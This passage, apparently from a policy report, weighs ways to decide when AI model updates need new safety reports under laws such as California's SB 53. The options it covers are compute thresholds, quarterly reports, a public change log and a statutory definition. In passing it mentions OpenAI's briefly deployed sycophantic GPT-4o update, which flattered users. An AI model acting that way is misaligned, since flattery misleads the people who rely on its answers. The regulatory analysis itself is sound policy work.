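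A test of capability alone would also have missed the drop in refusals that SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the screening tests should cover refusals and other behaviour. Developers would need to replace tests as models reached the maximum score, and someone other than the developer should help choose the replacements. Otherwise a company could keep using tests on which its models no longer improve.

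### Compute since the last report

Lawmakers could instead put a number on the criterion that Meta already uses. A developer would owe a report when:

training compute added since the last report ÷ total compute at the last report > 10%

Suppose the last report covered a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and each update adds 6 × 10^24, or 3%. The developer would need a new report at the fourth update, when the additions reached 12%. It could predict this months in advance and schedule its tests. The rule would add hardly any work for the updates in between.

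It would also be easy to get around. Yew and colleagues use the term "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. One of their examples is a small Chrysler car from 2001, designed to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. Chrysler imported it as a passenger car to avoid a tax on light trucks, then removed the rear seats so it counted as a light truck again.

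An AI developer could more simply train for 9% and get the rest of the improvement from tools and longer reasoning, so a compute rule works better as a backstop than as the only trigger. It would catch a long series of training runs that the developer had individually judged insubstantial.

Outsiders would also need the compute figures, which SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish. Developers would object that the figures help competitors estimate their costs. Publishing only the percentage of compute added since the last report would reveal less, but an auditor would have to check it.

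### A fixed calendar

With a quarterly deadline, a developer would report on every version in service four times a year. No one would have to decide which changes were substantial, and a developer couldn't avoid reporting by dividing a large update into small ones. The workload would also be predictable, whereas a separate report for each release would mean about 39 reports a year at OpenAI's autumn release pace.

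The disadvantage of quarterly reports is delay. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for less than a week, so a quarterly report would most likely have described a model that users no longer had. On the same schedule, customers might have used GPT-6.2 Sol for almost three months before reading that its hacking ability had reached the highest risk level. Quarterly reports are therefore a reasonable way to cover small changes, but a poor substitute for a report at release when a change is dangerous.

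Readers might also prefer four reports a year to 39. If five developers each published at OpenAI's pace, they would produce almost 200 documents a year, and recent system cards have run to more than 200 pages. Few people outside the companies could keep up. Regular reports can also end up largely copied from the previous one. Requiring developers to list every change since the last report on the first page would help readers more than another full set of tables.

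### A public change log

A change log would require much less writing. For each change, the developer would publish a dated entry with a few fixed fields:

- which model names and products the change affects;
- whether it involves the weights, system prompt, tools, safeguards or computation per answer;
- which safety tests the developer reran, and where to find the results;
- which earlier results it still relies on.

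The developer could publish the log entry on the day of the change, so the entry wouldn't delay the update. For GPT-4o, the log would have shown that OpenAI altered the weights in late April 2025. Users who noticed something wrong would have known that the update was a possible cause, though the log wouldn't have revealed the sycophancy itself.

Developers could fairly object that they run many small experiments at once, some on a tiny share of users, and that a log of every one would be unreadable. They could also object that announcing a looser filter might tell attackers when to try again. Lawmakers could solve most of the first problem by applying the rule only to changes that reach more than 1% of users or last longer than a week. For sensitive safeguards, they could copy SB 53's redaction rule, so that the entry showed that a safeguard had changed but not how.

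Vague entries, like those in Google's release notes for its Gemini app, would be harder to prevent. Fixed fields would force a company to be somewhat more precise, and a false entry would be easier to penalise than a vague one.

A log would also give outsiders a cheaper way to find missing documents than any other proposal would. They can already detect some silent updates, though not all, by sending a model short prompts. If their tests showed a lasting change and the log had no entry for that week, a regulator would have good reason to ask why.

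A change log is the best first step for changes that no rule now covers, because it takes so little effort. It can't replace a safety report, since an entry might record that the developer reran no tests. But that would still be useful to a customer deciding whether to switch to the new version.

### A definition in law

In its findings, SB 53 calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by frontier developers. That goal is hard to reconcile with the act's failure to define substantial modification, a central term that each large company interprets in its own framework. A definition would give the Attorney General a standard to enforce. It would also help smaller frontier developers, which must report on substantial modifications but don't have to publish a test for them.

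AB 2013's definition would cover too much. Companies release most updates because they perform better, so nearly every point release would materially change a model's performance. A narrower definition could cover any change that, compared with the last reported version, materially increases a dangerous capability or weakens a safeguard. Developers could still dispute what "materially" means, but they would have to argue about risk, and couldn't dismiss a change just because it was outside the weights.

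The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good argument against writing a list of benchmarks into a statute, since the list would soon be out of date. It is a weaker argument against the narrower definition, which doesn't specify any test or amount of compute.

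Lawmakers could also let an agency revise the details. New York's new AI office can probably do this now, but in California the Legislature would first have to give an agency that power. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the state's legislative session ended with the governor's 30 September signing deadline, so an amendment would have to wait for the next session.

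ARI considers this a smaller problem for California than for Congress, because the state passes hundreds of substantial bills a year and can revise its law fairly quickly. A revision would still take months, and a developer might release a dozen updates in that time. The rules would be easier to keep current if the statute gave a broad definition and an agency set the numbers. Developers would have less certainty, though, because they might have to change their tests whenever the agency changed its numbers.

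### Publishing part of the confidential record

None of these changes to the triggers would make public the documents that regulators already hold. The AI Office could partly do so by publishing the date of each Model Report update and the general reason for it, such as new training, a new tool or an incident. Customers would then know that a developer had reassessed a model and could ask for more information. The main drawback is that a date might reveal an unannounced release or a security flaw that the developer hadn't yet fixed. Waiting a month or two to publish would reduce that risk.

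California could add the summaries of internal use to its annual report on safety incidents, but keeping developers anonymous would be difficult because so few have to file them. If the state reported that one developer had found a serious risk from an unreleased model, journalists could narrow it to a handful of companies. The Office of Emergency Services could instead publish totals, such as how many summaries it received and how many described a higher risk than the same developer's previous one. The totals wouldn't identify which model had changed, but they would show whether the risks inside these companies were rising.
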